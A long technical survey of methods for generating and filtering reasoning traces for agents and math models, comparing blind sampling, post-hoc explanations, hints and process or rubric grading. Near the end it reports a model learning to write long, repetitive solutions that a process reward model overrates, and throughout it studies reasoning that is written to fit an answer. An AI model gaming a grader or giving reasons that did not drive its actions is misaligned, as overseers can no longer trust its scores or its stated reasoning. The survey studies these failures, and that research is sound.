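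- *Logical coherence.* Correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, so α > β. They expect this of a model that has learned from a vast amount of text.
- *Stable advantage estimation.* The group is large enough for its average and standard deviation to be reliable, and the rewards in it are not all the same.

The proof takes a few lines. The average reward is μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Responses with sound reasoning earn α on average, and those with unsound reasoning earn β, so their expected advantages are

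(α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and

(β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning.

If α > β, the expected advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable, so the share of sound reasoning rises on average. This holds however small *p* is, as long as it isn't zero.

On the hard step above, where μ = 0.235 and σ = 0.42, sound reasoning has an expected advantage of +1.57 and unsound reasoning has one of −0.08. But an individual unsound response that happens to match scores +1.80, the same as a sound one that matches. The average for unsound reasoning is negative only because its many failures score −0.55 each, a penalty that a filter does not apply.

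In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a more general version of the condition for rewards from faulty tests, such as a set of program tests that passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones. The outcome of training depends on the rate at which good solutions pass minus the rate at which bad ones do. If this difference is positive, the share of bad solutions falls toward zero. If it is zero, the share stays the same, and if it is negative, the share grows toward one. In experiments with a small model writing Python programs, they corrupted the rewards by varying amounts, and accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts. A match can be treated as a faulty test of whether a thought is sound, and the difference is then α − β.

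Their equation also shows how fast the sound share grows. With two kinds of solution, the growth rate is proportional to (α − β) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²/σ. At the match rates used above, growth is about 22 times slower on the hard step than on the easy one. So even if the theorem is right about the direction of change, the sound share may barely change on steps where sound reasoning is rare.

### Repeating the filter

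Filtering has a simpler counterpart to the theorem. Suppose that a student model learns to write thoughts with exactly the kept distribution, that developers sample from the student and filter again, and that α and β stay fixed. Each round then multiplies the odds of soundness by α/β, so after *n* rounds

odds of soundness = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) · (α/β)ⁿ.

With α/β = 4.5, the sound share on the hard step rises from 5% to 19%, 52%, 83% and 96% over four rounds. With β = 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the sound share takes eight rounds to pass 50%. With β = 0.85, it takes 52 rounds.

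The assumptions conflict, though, if the developers filter the same steps again. Because every kept thought is paired with the recorded action, a student that reproduced those pairs perfectly would take that action after both sound and unsound thoughts. α and β would then both be 1, and the next round of filtering would not favor sound thoughts. Phan and colleagues saw STaR approach this state. On 19 of the 27 tasks, it had learned its kept rationales so well that it would almost certainly repeat them in the next round. They point out that once every question has a rationale that leads to the correct answer, a model that always repeats those rationales has reached the best possible score on the training set. The score is the same even if some of the rationales are wrong.

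New steps only partly avoid this problem. Fine-tuning on a lucky match trains the model to take the right action after an unsound thought. If the model does the same on new screens, β rises.

In reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall as training proceeds, which would widen the gap and speed up learning. In their own training run on mathematics, the share of sound reasoning among correct answers did rise steadily, and trained models did better on some new problems in tests that required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. But after 180 steps, nearly all answers to most of the easier training questions were correct, while a checking model still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of responses. That is only possible if flawed reasoning now usually led to the correct answer. For example, if 98% of answers are correct and a fifth of those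 follow unsound reasoning, β is at least about 0.91. α and β are then so close that the reward barely distinguishes sound reasoning from unsound. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that logical coherence can fail when a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce the bias.

### Obvious buttons and guessable clicks

Selection by outcome can work even when there are few possible answers. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle with only two possible answers. The model receives the links of two separate chains in an arbitrary order, along with a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. A guess is right half the time, but they prove that a simplified, one-layer Transformer rewarded only for the final answer learns to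 follow the chain link by link. This requires training data with enough easy cases, where the starting point is near the end of its chain. Without them, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow longer.

This result depends on how the puzzle is constructed. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve every case without writing intermediate steps, so a model that solves them all must rely on the steps it writes. For many clicks, a model doesn't need to write intermediate steps.

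A click anywhere inside the target's box usually counts as a match, so an agent chooses among elements, not pixels. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a web agent's decision to eleven action types and at most 64 boxes in its offline tests. Picking a box at random would still succeed less than 2% of the time when all 64 are present. Lucky matches are common because the instruction and the screenshot often point to one box.

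Gan and colleagues show how often the instruction and screenshot are enough to determine the correct action. They added small networks that read a model's internal state after it has taken in both but before it writes anything. With a 4-billion-parameter model, these networks chose the correct action on 81.0% of steps in one set of single-step web tasks, against 84.1% when the model wrote its action out. On unfamiliar websites in a harder collection, the figures were 37.9% and 40.9%. When the networks acted only if their confidence was high, they decided between 12% and 64% of steps, depending on the test set, with almost no loss of overall accuracy, so the context was enough on those steps. But the model had learned to write actions without thoughts, so the experiment can't show that an agent that does write a thought would ignore it.

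A developer can estimate β by letting the model act without a thought. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2025) compared commercial models with and without reasoning on 500 AndroidControl tasks. Given the task and the earlier actions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the recorded action 43% of the time without reasoning and 44% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 46% of the time without reasoning and 45.6% with it. Reasoning did affect which tasks Gemini got right. The reasoning version failed on 9% of the tasks that the ordinary version got right, and succeeded on about as many that the ordinary version got wrong. Part of that difference may come from the two versions being separate models.

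A match rate of 43% without reasoning gives a rough value of β for a thought that adds nothing, such as "Proceed to the next step." With α at 0.9, a match then multiplies the odds of soundness by 2.1 instead of 4.5, and the share of sound thoughts on the hard step reaches 10% instead of 19%. The 43% is an average, and the rate varies widely between steps. On a screen with one obvious button, α might be 0.98 and β 0.95, and filtering would raise the share of sound thoughts from 60% to 61%.

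*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a language model trained by reinforcement learning, describes a filter for questions that can be answered correctly without reasoning. The developers first drop multiple-choice and true/false questions because their answers are easy to guess. They then ask a model to answer each remaining general question without reasoning, and remove the question if any of eight attempts is correct. This test would remove a question with β = 0.2 83% of the time. Applied to the phone recordings, it would remove at least the 43% or so of steps that a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches on its first attempt. Those steps could still teach the agent which actions to take, but a match on them gives little evidence about the thoughts.

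For agents, α can also be low because a recording contains only one of several valid actions. Suppose half of the sound thoughts on the shopping page lead to the search box, but the person clicked Filter, so that α is 0.45. Suppose also that unsound thoughts tend to end in a click on Filter, the most prominent button, so that β is 0.6. The theorem's condition then fails, and the filter reduces the sound share from 60% to 53%. This reversal is rare in mathematics problems with a single correct answer, since every sound argument reaches that answer.

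## Thoughts written before the action is known and thoughts written to explain it

Qin and colleagues' causal argument for thought bootstrapping starts from the fact that the model wrote the thought without the recorded action. How much this matters depends on how thoughts differ when the model has the action. Many developers supply the action because they then need only one sample to get a thought for each recorded step.

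### Explaining a given action

In ActRe, the model writes the thought for step *n* from everything up to that step and the recorded action:

*t*ₙ = model(instruction, (*o*₁, *t*₁, *a*₁), …, (*o*ₙ₋₁, *t*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁), *o*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

The thought then becomes part of the context for step *n* + 1, so an invented reason at one step can affect later ones. The prompt also includes instructions to use particular patterns of reasoning, such as dividing the task into parts, trying something to see what happens, and reflecting on a failed operation. A model that follows these instructions may describe a click as an experiment even if the person knew what the button did.

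He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, call their version thought completion. Two annotators recorded 312 tasks on Windows in one day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each recorded action, along with the task, the earlier actions and thoughts, and the screenshot, and wrote the thought behind the action. The same model then proposed its own thoughts and actions at each recorded screen, and He and colleagues kept these without requiring the actions to match the recorded ones. The recordings contain at most about 3,600 steps, so most of the 27,000 training examples came from this second stage. An agent trained on all the examples did better than one trained only on the explained steps, but it had at least seven times as much data, which may account for the difference.

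In STaR's rationalization, the hint is a mark beside the correct answer, such as "grocery cart" for a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The usual filter still applies, but the training example omits the hint, so the model appears to have written the rationale without it. Zelikman and colleagues found that adding rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of those training problems.

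The superficial fit that worried Qin and colleagues is easy to produce, because a model can give a plausible reason for almost any click, including a mistaken one. If someone looking for a waterproof jacket hit Sort by accident, the explanation might be "Sorting will bring the most relevant jackets to the top." Blind samples would rarely match that click.

Recordings also contain actions that depend on something only the person knew. Suppose someone types "42 Elm Road" into a delivery form, and the address appears nowhere in the instruction or on the screen. A model that hasn't seen the action has almost no chance of typing that address, but one that has seen it can write "The delivery address is 42 Elm Road, so I will enter it." An agent trained on that thought learns to state addresses it cannot know.

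### Using the action to generate or to select

Blind sampling also uses the recorded action, but only after the thoughts are written, to filter them. The thoughts that remain follow the posterior, P(*t* | *x*, *a*\*). A model that explains the action samples from some distribution Q(*t* | *x*, *a*\*). If Q equaled the posterior, both methods would produce the same thoughts equally often, and nobody could tell from the dataset, or from an agent trained on it, which method the developer had used. Hiding the action is therefore useful only to the extent that real explanations differ from the posterior.

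Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating the hinted model as a proposal distribution, a standard device in statistics for sampling from one distribution and correcting toward another. The correction would give each explained thought a weight proportional to

P(*t* | *x*) · P(*a*\* | *x*, *t*) / Q(*t* | *x*, *a*\*).

The thought about 42 Elm Road would get almost no weight, because the model would almost never write it without knowing the action. STaR, ActRe and thought completion don't apply such weights, so they give a thought like this full weight in training.

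Filtering limits how unusual a kept thought can be. Since no match rate exceeds 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(*t* | *x*, *a*\*) ≤ P(*t* | *x*) / *q*,

where *q* is the average match rate in that context. With *q* = 0.05, a thought can be at most 20 times as common among kept samples as it was before filtering. If the model writes a certain sentence once in a million blind attempts, that sentence can't appear in more than one in 50,000 kept thoughts. Explanations have no such limit.

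Blind sampling is useful in practice because the model can write every kept thought without the recorded action, which an agent at work won't have either. But this holds only for the model that did the sampling. Thoughts used to train a different model may be unlike anything that model would write.

### How a visible answer shapes a trace

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of "anchoring" to find out how much real explanations depend on the answer. The study used open-ended questions people had asked chatbots, so each "answer" is a full written response. Below, *x* is the question, *y* is the response and *r* is the reasoning trace.

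*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's own vocabulary that appears in the trace. It counts only content words *w* that are in the response but not in the question:

lexical = Σ idf(*w*) · min(*n*ᵣ(*w*), *n*ᵧ(*w*)) / Σ idf(*w*) · *n*ᵧ(*w*).

Here *n*ᵣ and *n*ᵧ count how often the word occurs in the trace and in the response, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer words.

*Trajectory anchoring* is the average amount by which seeing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace:

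trajectory = (1/|*r*|) Σₖ [ H(next token | *x*, *r*₁…*r*ₖ₋₁) − H(next token | *x*, *y*, *r*₁…*r*ₖ₋₁) ],

where H is entropy and |*r*| is the number of tokens in the trace. If the model is torn equally between four tokens without the response and between two with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and that position contributes 1 bit.

*Probabilistic anchoring* is the reverse, the extent to which the trace makes the response predictable. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token of the response,

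probabilistic = (ℓ(*y* | *x*, *r*) − ℓ(*y* | *x*)) / (−ℓ(*y* | *x*)), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If each token of the response takes an average of 2 bits to encode without the trace and 1.2 bits with it, the score is 0.4. A sound derivation should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so Peng and colleagues treat only a disproportionately high score as a sign of a problem.

They compared several ways of writing a trace with the response in view. They used reference traces to set the scale for the table's anchoring scores, with blind traces at the low end and copies of the response at the high end. The last three columns give the percentage scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on each kind of trace. The benchmarks cover open-ended requests (ArenaHard), long conversations (MultiChallenge) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

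| How the model wrote the trace | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Told so more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
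| Outline first, by a model trained to do so | – | – | – | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the traces' word overlap with it, but trajectory anchoring, which measures how much the traces depend on the answer, rose by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, since they have to keep checking for it. The entropy scores are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show that the model is checking anything. The effect also depends on the measure. Their earlier measure, based on how uncertainty varies over a trace, fell from 10.9 to 10.7 under the ordinary instruction but rose to 11.5 under the forceful one.

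Their remedy is to have the model write an outline first. Each line has one of eight labels, such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack, and a short description without results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the outline, with the answer still available. Models often left out labels or included results in the outline, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to follow the format. The fine-tuned model's traces gave the best scores in all three benchmark columns.

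Before this training, though, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME, so every version of the training made it much worse at competition mathematics. Peng and colleagues think visible answers teach a direct, confident style that fails when the model doesn't already know the answer. But they also say the training questions included little competition mathematics. The comparison has no model trained on blind traces, so it can't separate these two possible causes.

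They did compare blind and explained traces in a smaller experiment on ArenaHard, with 16,000 questions. Blind traces scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the model that wrote them chose the best of three. Plain explanations scored 44.0, explanations written from an outline 48.2, and those from the model trained to write outlines 55.1. The order was the same when a different model wrote the traces. These results somewhat support the claim that blind thoughts make better annotations than ActRe's, although the margin is small and the task is writing, not clicking. They also show that a careful method of explaining can do better than blind sampling.

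The results in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) give no sign that hiding the correct answer makes a model's reasoning sounder, though the measures are coarse. Ling, Liu and colleagues had four models reason with and without the answer and scored the traces with ROSCOE, a set of automatic quality measures. The scores showed no consistent difference on a set of reading problems or a set of logical inferences. On CosmosQA, which tests everyday inferences about short passages, all four models scored slightly higher with the answer. In a second test, the models looked for errors in reasoning that someone else had written, and seeing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

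### When no sample can match

Blind sampling works only if the model has a reasonable chance of reproducing the recorded action. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) predicts what particular people will say next, including two US Supreme Court justices and two British prime ministers. Each action is a whole spoken turn or written comment, which no practical number of samples would reproduce exactly. Agents face a milder form of this problem whenever the person in the recording typed a message.

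Zhu and colleagues define reasoning as the hidden process that led the person from the context to the action, and rationalization as an explanation produced from the context and the action together. In their example, someone in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but thirst would lead more naturally to water. "I like orange juice" explains the particular choice and helps predict the next one.

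Their method, Recon, keeps the explanations and adds a test. A model that has seen the action writes four candidate explanations and is told not to reveal the action in them. In a second call, a model gets the context and one candidate, but not the action, and tries to reproduce what the person said. Another model judges how close the result is in style, intent and values, and Recon keeps the candidate with the closest result. Ye and colleagues' check for phone agents works in much the same way, except that their model sees only the thought. The instruction not to reveal the action may have the side effect that Peng and colleagues measured, but an explanation like thirst should fail the test, because it would lead the model in the second call to order water.

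To test the selected explanations, Zhu and colleagues placed them beside examples of the person's past behaviour and had a model predict new turns. Excluding ties, a judging model chose these predictions over those made with a single unselected explanation 54.7% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini. The first figure was 52.1% with a judge from another company's model family, so the gain is small. When they predicted a justice's turns using another justice's examples and explanations, the rate fell from 61.3% to 49.0%, which suggests the benefit comes from information about the individual.

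One of their baselines is close to the method behind UI-TARS. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write both the reasoning and the action from the context alone, and rewarded it only for how closely its action resembled the real one. Its reasoning won just 38.4% of comparisons with ordinary explanations, so it was less useful than reasoning written to fit the known action. Reinforcement learning may have made the model better at producing the action without making its reasoning informative, and a single round of filtering would do this to a lesser extent. Still, the result counts against assuming that reasoning is better because it was written without knowing the action.

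Zhu and colleagues also say plainly that an explanation from which a model can reconstruct the action need not be the person's true reason.

### What hints add

Blind sampling also yields no usable traces at steps where every attempt fails. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, tested whether help at those steps is useful. They used 2,500 competition mathematics problems and three models. One writes the reasoning, a stronger one with a reference solution acts as a tutor, and a small one is trained on the finished traces.

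When the first model's solution is wrong, the tutor cuts off everything after the last paragraph that made progress. It then adds a hint in the first model's style, and the first model continues from there. Hints range in strength from naming only the next goal to carrying out the single step on which the model is stuck. The first model often ignored hints or stopped reasoning straight after them, so Mahdavi and colleagues blocked it from ending its reasoning and from writing words such as "Wait" and "But" for 200 tokens after each hint.

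Of the 2,130 traces that ended in an accepted solution, 768 needed no hint. The table compares students trained on different sets of traces. Graders scored the proofs from 0 to 7.

| Training traces | Number | AIME 2024–2026 | Mean proof score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 |
| Correct unaided attempts only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 |
| Accepted solutions, with hints where needed | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 |
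| The same, without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 |

Outcome filtering (the second row) did little better than using every attempt. Both hinted sets improved on it, but each clearly on only one measure. The full set gained 0.17 points on proofs, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.27, and the cleaned set gained 4.6 percentage points on AIME. These comparisons favour hints somewhat, because the first model had only one unaided attempt at each problem. More attempts would have solved some of the problems it failed and enlarged the filtered set. The tutor is also a stronger model, so the hints may contain knowledge the first model lacked.

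The hinted traces were less like what a model would write unaided. Their median surprisal under the base version of the model that wrote them was 0.38 nats per token, compared with 0.25 for unaided traces, though part of that gap may be because the hinted traces were for harder problems. Students trained on them still performed better, so a trace's usefulness doesn't depend only on how likely a model is to write it.

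The student trained on the cleaned set also wrote passages resembling hints to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts, with no tutor present. Students trained without hints never did. These passages tended to come at difficult points, and the student explored more widely after them. Mahdavi and colleagues don't show that this behavior caused the better scores.

### What visible labels leak

A student can also copy something much less helpful, such as a teacher's references to an answer the student is not given. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 patient histories with the correct diagnoses and asked it to reason toward each diagnosis. They told it to mention the diagnosis explicitly only at the end, but its reasoning still included sentences such as "I think the ground truth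 is Nemaline myopathy." A student model a fifth of the teacher's size then learned to produce these traces from the histories alone.

The student was given 2,000 new cases without their diagnoses. In 33.9% of them, it wrote that the ground truth was a particular disease. That disease was wrong in 89.1% of those cases, and the student usually went on to give it as its diagnosis. The teacher never wrote the phrase when it worked on the same cases without the diagnoses. Filtering blind samples would therefore have kept the phrase almost entirely out of the training data, for the same reason that it would keep out 42 Elm Road.

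Singh and colleagues trained a second student after deleting these sentences from the traces. It was right in 19.6% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher working without the diagnoses. Only the second student's lead over the teacher was statistically significant. All these scores are low, and retrieving the training case with the most similar wording gave the right disease 39% of the time. They did not train a student on blind traces, so the study shows that visible labels can do harm and that cleaning up the traces helps, but not that blind traces would have been better. Deleting phrases removes only the leaks that a search can find. If the teacher played down symptoms pointing to another disease because it had been given the diagnosis, that reasoning would remain in the data.

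### What hiding the action secures

Hiding the recorded action from the model keeps out thoughts that rely on information the agent won't have, and makes it hard for the model to give plausible reasons for mistakes in the recording. It doesn't recover the person's own reason, since a model can match the click for a different reason.

Withholding the known action also doesn't stop the model from predicting one itself. If an agent settles on a click while processing the screenshot, as Gan and colleagues' experiment suggests is possible, its blind thought may still explain an action the model has already chosen.

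Trajectory anchoring wouldn't detect this. The measure is based on how much the model's uncertainty falls when it receives the answer. If the model has already predicted the click, receiving it changes almost nothing, and the score is close to zero even if the thought had no part in the choice. A low score is evidence that the thought doesn't depend on information from the recording, but the thought may still not have influenced the action.

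## Unsound reasoning that is kept and sound reasoning that is rejected

A filter that compares only actions can keep unsound reasoning and reject sound reasoning. On the shopping page, it keeps sample B, whose reasoning rests on a false belief, and rejects sample E, whose reasoning is sound. Hiding the recorded action from the model does not prevent either mistake.

### What makes a thought sound

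A thought is sound if its claims about the task, the screen and the earlier steps are true and give a good reason to expect the action to advance the task. By this definition, samples B, C and D are unsound, even though D makes no false claims, and sample E is sound.

The error in B doesn't change the click on Filter, so matching that one click doesn't detect it. But an agent that believes the list already shows only waterproof jackets will then set only the price in the Filter panel, and may end up buying a cotton jacket for £40.

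Some reasoning is hard to classify as sound or unsound. A strict reader would fail a thought for any error, while a lenient one would overlook an error that the model corrects in its next sentence, or a miscalculation that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Studies differ in how strict they are, so their rates of unsound reasoning are only roughly comparable.

### Spurious programs and early audits

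Researchers met this problem before language models wrote reasoning traces. In semantic parsing, a system translates a question into a short program and runs it to get the answer. Developers who had only questions and answers to train on searched for programs that returned the known answer. Some programs returned it by accident, and researchers called these spurious. For example, a program that reads the last row of a table correctly answers "Which city hosted the most recent games?" if the table is in date order, but fails if the order is alphabetical.

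Zelikman and colleagues similarly warned that many poor rationales pass STaR's filter when a guess is often right, as with yes-or-no questions. They left open how to remove these rationales.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) automatically scored solutions from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, by the final answer alone. They also checked the reasoning by hand and found that an average of 8% of solutions with a correct answer had flawed reasoning. The rate varied with the difficulty of the problem, from under 5% to 30%.

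Unsound reasoning behind correct answers was far more common on yes-or-no questions. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) tested Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining several facts. It answered 59% of them correctly. GPT-4, which was given the relevant facts for each question, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct solutions. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

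About 11% of all solutions had both a correct answer and valid reasoning. If valid reasoning always led to the correct answer, the model was right after invalid reasoning about 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Under the same assumption, keeping only correct answers raised the share of solutions with valid reasoning from 11% to just 19%.

### Flawed solutions with correct answers

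Later models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions across a variety of models, datasets and sampling methods. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct final answers only, and had four PhD students read its solutions to 170 mathematics problems. The students found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with correct answers (38%). The table lists the kinds of flaw they found.

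| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then stating that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the correct value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
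| Irrelevant error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. One more line would fix a solution that forgets to check that *x* is not zero, so the 38% includes some reasoning that a lenient reader would accept. Other solutions are wrong throughout. In one problem, a process moves a point by reflecting it, shifting it and reflecting it again. The question gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The model treated each of the three movements as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because every two rounds happen to return the point to where it was. A model that learned this method would fail on a process that didn't repeat.

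*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning, using Anthropic's Claude as the judge. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Model | Judge | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva | People | 8% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Llama-2 7B, yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81% |
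| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after outcome-based training | People | 38% |
| Ye, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning | Claude | 26% |
| Ye, Yu and colleagues | The same model after GRPO | Claude | 8% |

The last two rows suggest that outcome-based training can make reasoning sounder, as Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts, although the two measurements used different sets of problems. The rates also depend heavily on how easy the answer is to guess, and all of them come from questions with written answers. When a screen has one or two plausible buttons, guessing the right click is more like guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question than to a competition mathematics problem, so the rate of unsound reasoning among thoughts kept for screen recordings could be well above 8%.

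Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, at least on selected questions. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had followed flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of the time. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were unusually easy to get right for the wrong reasons, so these rates are not typical. Some of o4-mini's apparent flaws may have been steps it left out of its very short solutions.

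### Miracle Steps

In a Miracle Step, the reasoning gets stuck or goes wrong, and then the correct result appears without a derivation. This could happen if the model had another way to reach the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues had their small model answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On one of the benchmarks, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

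The correct answer was in the list for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had another flaw. This fits the idea that the model jumps to an answer it can already produce. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized many of the answers from its original training data, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

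Agents have a similar shortcut on screens where the right button is obvious without any reasoning.

### Failed tool calls that earn full reward

Outcome-based training also rewards bad steps in long agent runs. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using Python. A run earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct, even if some of the model's code had failed.

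With ordinary GRPO, the share of code calls that failed in correctly answered runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model. A failed call doesn't prove that the thought before it was unsound. An agent that reads an error message and fixes the mistake is reasoning well, but the reward reinforces the mistake as strongly as the fix.

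Shang and colleagues reduced these errors by changing which runs the model learned from. They generated 32 runs per problem and kept 16, choosing about half of the wrong runs at random and about half of the correct ones with a preference for clean runs. Each correct run received a penalty equal to the share of its code calls that failed, plus a penalty for bad formatting. Its chance of being kept was inversely proportional to its total penalty, so a well-formatted run with a quarter of its calls failing was three times as likely to be kept as one with three quarters failing. With this selection, failures kept falling, accuracy rose and solutions became shorter.

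They also tried to remove correct runs that contained repetition. This made the model worse, because the repetition detector couldn't distinguish pointless repetition from two similar calls that checked a result with different inputs. A crude check on the steps can therefore discard reasoning that developers want to keep.

### Grading the reasoning

An obvious response to these findings is to check the reasoning as well as the answer, which Mang and colleagues did with rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a solution). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, designed to accept any valid method and to catch the flaws listed in their table. A rubric may, for example, require the solution to check a condition before using it, or to link each result to the one before. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to grade solutions with these rubrics, and its grade replaced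 the reward for a correct answer.

One model was trained on correct answers and another with rubrics, and both were tested on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved only if at least one attempt reached the correct answer with reasoning that Gemini approved. By this measure, the model trained on correct answers solved 26.7% of the problems and the model trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. When only the answer had to be correct, they solved 57.9% and 83.9%.

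Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, but that figure overstates the improvement. It leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini had graded as perfect, which are the ones that grading with the rubric cannot detect. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the new model wrote longer solutions with more opportunities for error. When people read a sample of solutions from both models, they found that 152 of the old model's 403 correct answers had flawed solutions, compared with 153 of the new model's 457. The number of sound solutions grew from 251 to 304, but the flawed share of correct answers fell only from 38% to 33%.

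Even among the solutions that the grader gave ten out of ten, 17.6% were flawed. The grader still detected flaws better than a model of the same size that had a list of common errors but no rubric for the problem.

### Filtering by process and outcome together

Ye, Yu and colleagues check the steps with a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. Their method, PROF, generates more responses than it needs and divides them into correct and incorrect. It averages the step scores of each correct response and keeps the responses with the highest averages. In one version it also drops incorrect responses whose steps score well, because their steps and outcome disagree too. The training data should end up with similar numbers of correct and incorrect responses.

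In a test of this ranking on 2,000 responses, dropping the lower half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones among them. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. The filter reduced the flawed share of correct responses from 26% to about 18%, but it also discarded about 44% of the sound ones.

PROF still improved training with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 51.7%, and the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%. PROF also helped RAFT++, which learns only from correct responses and so is the closest method to filtering by matches. RAFT++ scored 35.3% with four responses per problem, 37.8% with eight, and 39.3% when PROF selected four of the eight, so the gain came from better selection as well as more samples.

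When Ye, Yu and colleagues added the step scores directly to the reward, accuracy fell to 47.3%, below ordinary GRPO, as the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that the process reward model scored highly. Using the scores only to choose among responses puts less pressure on the model to exploit scoring errors.

### Errors made by the judge

The value of a second check depends on how often the judge accepts flawed reasoning and rejects sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of their human readers. Gemini accepted 9 of about 300 flawed solutions and rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. Keeping only the solutions it accepted would have raised the sound share from 65% to 98%, but would have discarded 17% of the sound solutions.

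The calculation used for matches also applies to these checks. A sound solution was about 28 times as likely as a flawed one to pass Gemini's check, while PROF's ranking favoured sound solutions by a factor of only 1.6. On the hard step in the earlier example, 19% of matched thoughts are sound. A check as good as Gemini's would raise that share to about 87%, and one like PROF's would raise it to about 28%.

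Judging an agent's thoughts is probably harder than judging mathematics. When Gemini judged the mathematics, it had the correct answer, and everything it needed to check was in the text. To reject sample B, a judge has to see in the screenshot that the list still contains jackets that aren't waterproof. If the judge is the same model that wrote the thought, it may misread the screenshot in the same way.

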